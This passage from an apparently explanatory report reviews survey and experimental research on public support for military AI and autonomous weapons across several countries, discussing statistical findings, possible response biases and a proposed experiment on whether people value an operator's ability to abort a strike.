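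Jungherr and colleagues write that all the averages lie above the midpoint of the scale, which they give as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The error affects only the British score for the autonomous weapon, 3.89, which they correctly describe elsewhere in the paper as below the midpoint. With 767 British answers, the margin of error is about 0.14 points, so British opinion may be neutral on average. The German average of 4.15 is only just clear of neutral.

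The average British answer was neutral, but the answers were widely spread, with a standard deviation of 1.94. It would have been 2 if equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven answers. Many people in Britain therefore found the weapon clearly appropriate and many others found it clearly inappropriate.

In France, 28.5 percent of the answers to these questions were "cannot assess", compared with 6.6 percent in China. About 12 percent of the whole sample rated none of the six uses. These people were more likely to object to lethal autonomy on principle and to see little benefit in AI. The country averages exclude them and so probably overstate acceptance somewhat.

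### Which attitudes go with support

Jungherr and colleagues wanted to know whether people judge military AI mainly as a kind of AI, as a machine that decides to kill, or as a form of military power. They averaged each person's six ratings and used regression to estimate how much this average differs between people who differ in only one attitude. They measured most attitudes with three or four statements, which people also rated from 1 to 7.

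| Attitude | One of the statements | Difference in support for each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | AI will help governments plan and manage crises | +0.45 |
| Hawkishness | War is sometimes necessary to protect one's country's interests | +0.17 |
| Perceived risks of AI | AI is likely to cause widespread unemployment | +0.10 |
| Confidence in the international order | International rules help to secure peace | +0.10 |
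| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | −0.01 |

If two people match in age, sex, education, country and other attitudes, but one scores 6 on the benefits of AI and the other scores 3, the first person's support for military AI should be 1.35 points higher. A three-point gap in hawkishness goes with a difference in support of about half a point. The same gap in principled opposition goes with a difference of 0.03 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Trust in China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly made almost no difference overall. Together, these attitudes and characteristics account for about 39 percent of the variation in support.

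The researchers conclude that people treat military AI largely as an extension of the AI they already know, and that experience with "smart toasters" may matter more than fear of killer robots. The British questionnaire and the Estonian study also linked opinions of AI in general to opinions of its military uses. Neither this survey nor the Estonian study can show that the link is causal, but if it is, the armed forces could lose public support after a scandal over a medical chatbot, even if none of their own systems had failed.

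The result for principled opposition depends heavily on which uses were averaged. Only one of the six is a machine that kills by itself, and someone who believes that machines must never decide to kill has no reason to object to satellite analysis or evacuation routes. When the researchers analysed lethal and non-lethal uses separately, people with stronger principled opposition were slightly more favourable to the non-lethal uses (+0.03 for each point) and slightly less favourable to the lethal ones (−0.06). These effects largely cancel out in the combined score.

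### The autonomous weapon on its own

The researchers then repeated the analysis for the autonomous weapon alone, a check they had not planned in advance. They standardised the attitudes to make them comparable, so each figure below is the difference in rating for each additional standard deviation of the attitude.

| Attitude | All six uses | Autonomous weapon only |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | +0.63 | +0.74 |
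| Hawkishness | +0.23 | +0.13 |
| Perceived risks of AI | +0.13 | +0.19 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

Principled opposition to the autonomous weapon matters for how people rate it, but less than the perceived benefits of AI do. Someone who scored 7 for principled opposition would rate the weapon about half a point lower than someone who scored 3. The same difference in perceived benefits goes with a difference of more than two points. Hawkishness mattered less for the autonomous weapon than for military AI in general, so willingness to use force does not fully extend to letting a machine use it.

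The link may be weak partly because almost everybody agreed with the principle. Across the nine countries, agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control averaged 6.0 out of 7. When most answers are near the top of the scale, they cannot distinguish people who would never accept a weapon that makes such decisions from people who merely dislike the idea.

The answers also seem contradictory. Across the nine countries, respondents' average agreement that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable was 5.4, yet on average they rated a weapon that kills without human intervention as slightly more appropriate than not. In Spain the figures were 5.71 and 4.87, so some people must have condemned such weapons in general but accepted this one.

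The description of the weapon may explain this. Respondents read about an AI-controlled "defence system" that destroys "enemy units on the battlefield", which sounds more like the guns that protect ships than a drone searching a town. The description mentions no civilians, and some people may have imagined the enemy units as unmanned vehicles. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that the system is defensive and expect that principled opposition would matter more for an offensive weapon. Respondents may also have agreed readily with the study's statements about principle because those statements mention no enemy or battle.

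### Why people who see more risk support military AI more

Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who worry about AI to oppose its military use, but found that they were somewhat more supportive. The link was small, and it was stronger for the autonomous weapon than for the six uses together.

They offer several explanations. People who consider AI dangerous may expect hostile countries to use it, and conclude that their own country needs it too. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which each side arms because it fears the other. This explanation would fit the 2025 Gallup survey, in which support for autonomous weapons rose when people imagined that other countries had built them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) compared that reaction to the way American defence officials talk about competition with China. The experiment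 in *AI on the Battlefield?* is also consistent with this explanation. But these studies show only that a rival's weapons raise support, not that the people who change their minds are the ones who worry about AI.

The link may also reflect how important people think AI is. Someone who follows AI closely may expect it to cure diseases and put millions out of work, while someone who has hardly thought about it may give middling answers to every question. A high risk score would then partly reflect how seriously the person takes AI. Familiarity could have the same effect if people who know more about AI see both more benefits and more dangers.

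Another possible explanation, which the researchers do not discuss, is that some people tend to choose high numbers. On nearly every scale in the study, a high number meant agreement or approval, so a person who habitually ticks 6 would appear worried about AI, confident in international rules and keen on military AI. This habit could also explain why people with more confidence in the international order were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had predicted they would be less so. It could also hide part of the effect of principled opposition by pushing a negative figure up towards zero. Ipsos removed people who gave identical answers throughout, but not those who merely tended to choose high numbers. The British questionnaire may have had the same problem.

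The survey cannot decide between these explanations because it measured everything once, at the same time, and varied nothing. Researchers could test them separately:

- If the security dilemma is responsible, telling a random half of the sample that a rival is building such weapons should raise support most among people who worry about AI.
- If familiarity is responsible, the link should shrink when researchers compare people who know equally much about AI.
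- If a habit of choosing high numbers is responsible, the link should weaken when half the statements are reversed, so that worried people have to disagree with them.

The statements about risk cover unemployment, the manipulation of voters, threats to human existence and the danger of "losing control over our lives" as AI makes more decisions, but none mentions weapons or war. The statement about losing control is the closest to what the British focus groups feared, but the researchers combined it with the others into one score. People who fear a weapon that nobody can stop may therefore still be less supportive than average, even though people who worry about AI in general are more supportive.

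### Differences between countries

Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries. Two randomly chosen Germans are likely to differ far more in their support than the average German and the average American do. People's attitudes accounted for about half of the variation between countries.

China, Taiwan and Spain had the highest support for military AI and, in the same order, the highest expectations of AI's benefits. Average support was 0.60 points higher in China than in Finland. Chinese respondents also rated the benefits of AI 1.13 points higher, which by itself would predict a gap in support of about half a point. Britain was the second most hawkish of the nine countries, after China, but the least supportive of military AI.

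Support also varied among places near a threatening power. Taiwan gave the autonomous weapon its highest rating, 5.06, and people who fear an invasion have a reason to want a weapon described as a defence system. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, had the second-lowest overall support. Within Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who distrusted Russia more were more supportive, but only by about 0.05 points for each point of distrust. In Britain and the United States, people who trusted the United States more were slightly more supportive. Both findings about trust come from another analysis that the researchers had not planned.

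Comparisons between countries are approximate. The questionnaire was translated from German, and the researchers' statistical checks suggest that people in different countries may use the same scale somewhat differently. Respondents in China may also have been careful about criticising a military use of technology, even in an anonymous online survey.

In 2018 Ipsos found that 60 percent of people in its Chinese sample opposed autonomous weapons and 32 percent supported them. The Chinese average of 4.98 in 2026 is poor evidence that opinion has become more favourable, because the 2018 question was about lethal weapons that choose their own targets in war, while the 2026 question described a defence system.

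The survey also leaves out many of the countries where the subject matters most, including Ukraine, Russia, Israel, South Korea, Turkey and India. India was the only country with more supporters than opponents in the 2020 Ipsos poll.

### An experiment in four countries

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka had already tested three objections to autonomous weapons on Americans. They then worked with Anja Dahlmann on a new experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The resulting article, *Mind over Metal*, was published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2026, according to IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg.

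According to the Peace Research Center Prague, the researchers varied what people learned from the story about the risk that a weapon would misidentify its target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They registered the design beforehand, as Jungherr and colleagues had.

Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. The earlier experiment had shown that many Americans would switch to an autonomous drone once they learned that it made fewer mistakes than a human pilot. The new result makes it less likely that this response is peculiar to a rich country that fights most of its wars far from home and has used armed drones for years. Brazil, Germany and China have very different military histories, and China also has a different political system.

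The Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than those in the other three countries, which is compatible with a similar reaction to risk. To use invented numbers, if a warning about errors lowered support from 50 to 35 percent in China and from 35 to 20 percent in Germany, it would have the same effect in both countries, but more people in China would still support the weapon. Jungherr and colleagues also found high support in China, using different questions. Possible reasons are that, of the nine countries in their data, respondents in China expected the most from AI, were the most hawkish and had the weakest principled opposition to lethal autonomy.

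Support did not differ significantly when the enemy was a state. Many earlier experiments, including the American one by Rosendorf and colleagues, had used terrorists or insurgents. Millar and Moon had suspected that such enemies inflate support, in which case it should have been lower against a state. The result does not rule out a small effect. The state was also an aggressor, so the experiment does not show how people would react to an autonomous weapon used against protesters or a country that had done nothing wrong.

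People who react similarly to a warning may still disagree politically, because after a real strike they would have to decide whose figures to believe. In another article, summarised on Peace Research Center Prague's page *Ondřej Rosendorf*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue that people judge nuclear arms control by simple rules of thumb, so experts and politicians can easily sway them. Opinions on autonomous weapons may be just as easy to sway, since few people know much about these weapons.

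### The ability to stop a weapon

No published experiment on public opinion appears to vary whether a person can halt a weapon while keeping its error rate the same. This is a large gap, because people fear a weapon that nobody can stop partly because it might make mistakes and partly because nobody could remedy them. Researchers have directly tested only the fear of mistakes.

The nine-country survey nearly fills the gap. It includes software that advises people and a weapon that acts "without human intervention", but nothing in between, such as a weapon with a human on the loop. The phrase "without human intervention" is as ambiguous here as it was in the earlier Ipsos polls. None of the six uses involves nuclear weapons. Jungherr and colleagues call for experiments that describe different levels of human oversight.

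Earlier experiments have similar limits. Rosendorf and colleagues compared an autonomous drone with a remotely controlled one, so the two differed in who chose the target as well as who could call off the attack. Schwartz and Horowitz did not vary whether anyone could cancel the automated nuclear launch.

An abort command also prevents mistakes, so people who prefer a drone that an operator can call off may value the control itself or merely expect fewer dead civilians. A better test could separate these reasons by keeping the final error rate the same. Two groups would read that a drone hits the wrong target in 2 of every 100 attacks. One group would also read that an operator can abort until impact, and the other that nobody can stop the drone after launch.

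Suppose 40 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second accept the drone. A difference in expected errors could not explain the 10-point gap, at least among people who believed the figures. If acceptance were 40 percent in both groups, the abort command would matter to people only because it prevents mistakes, and a sufficiently accurate weapon would not need it. Two more groups could read about a drone that hits the wrong target in 10 of every 100 attacks, to test whether people value an abort command more when the machine is less reliable.

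Such an experiment would need about 1,500 people in each of its four groups, or 6,000 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Detecting a difference of 10 points would require only about 400 people in each group.

The description of the abort command would also matter. People might approve when told that "an operator can intervene" but change their minds on learning that the operator has two seconds, or that the enemy usually jams the link. Comparing responses to the short phrase and the full explanation would show whether public support depends on the control actually working or only on being told that it exists.

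The experimental design would have to change for nuclear weapons, since nobody can give a meaningful error rate for an event that has never happened. Researchers could instead vary whether officers can cancel an automated launch order, and whether the system belongs to the participants' own country or to an enemy. Participants may want an off switch on both countries' systems, or they may think their own country is safer without one.
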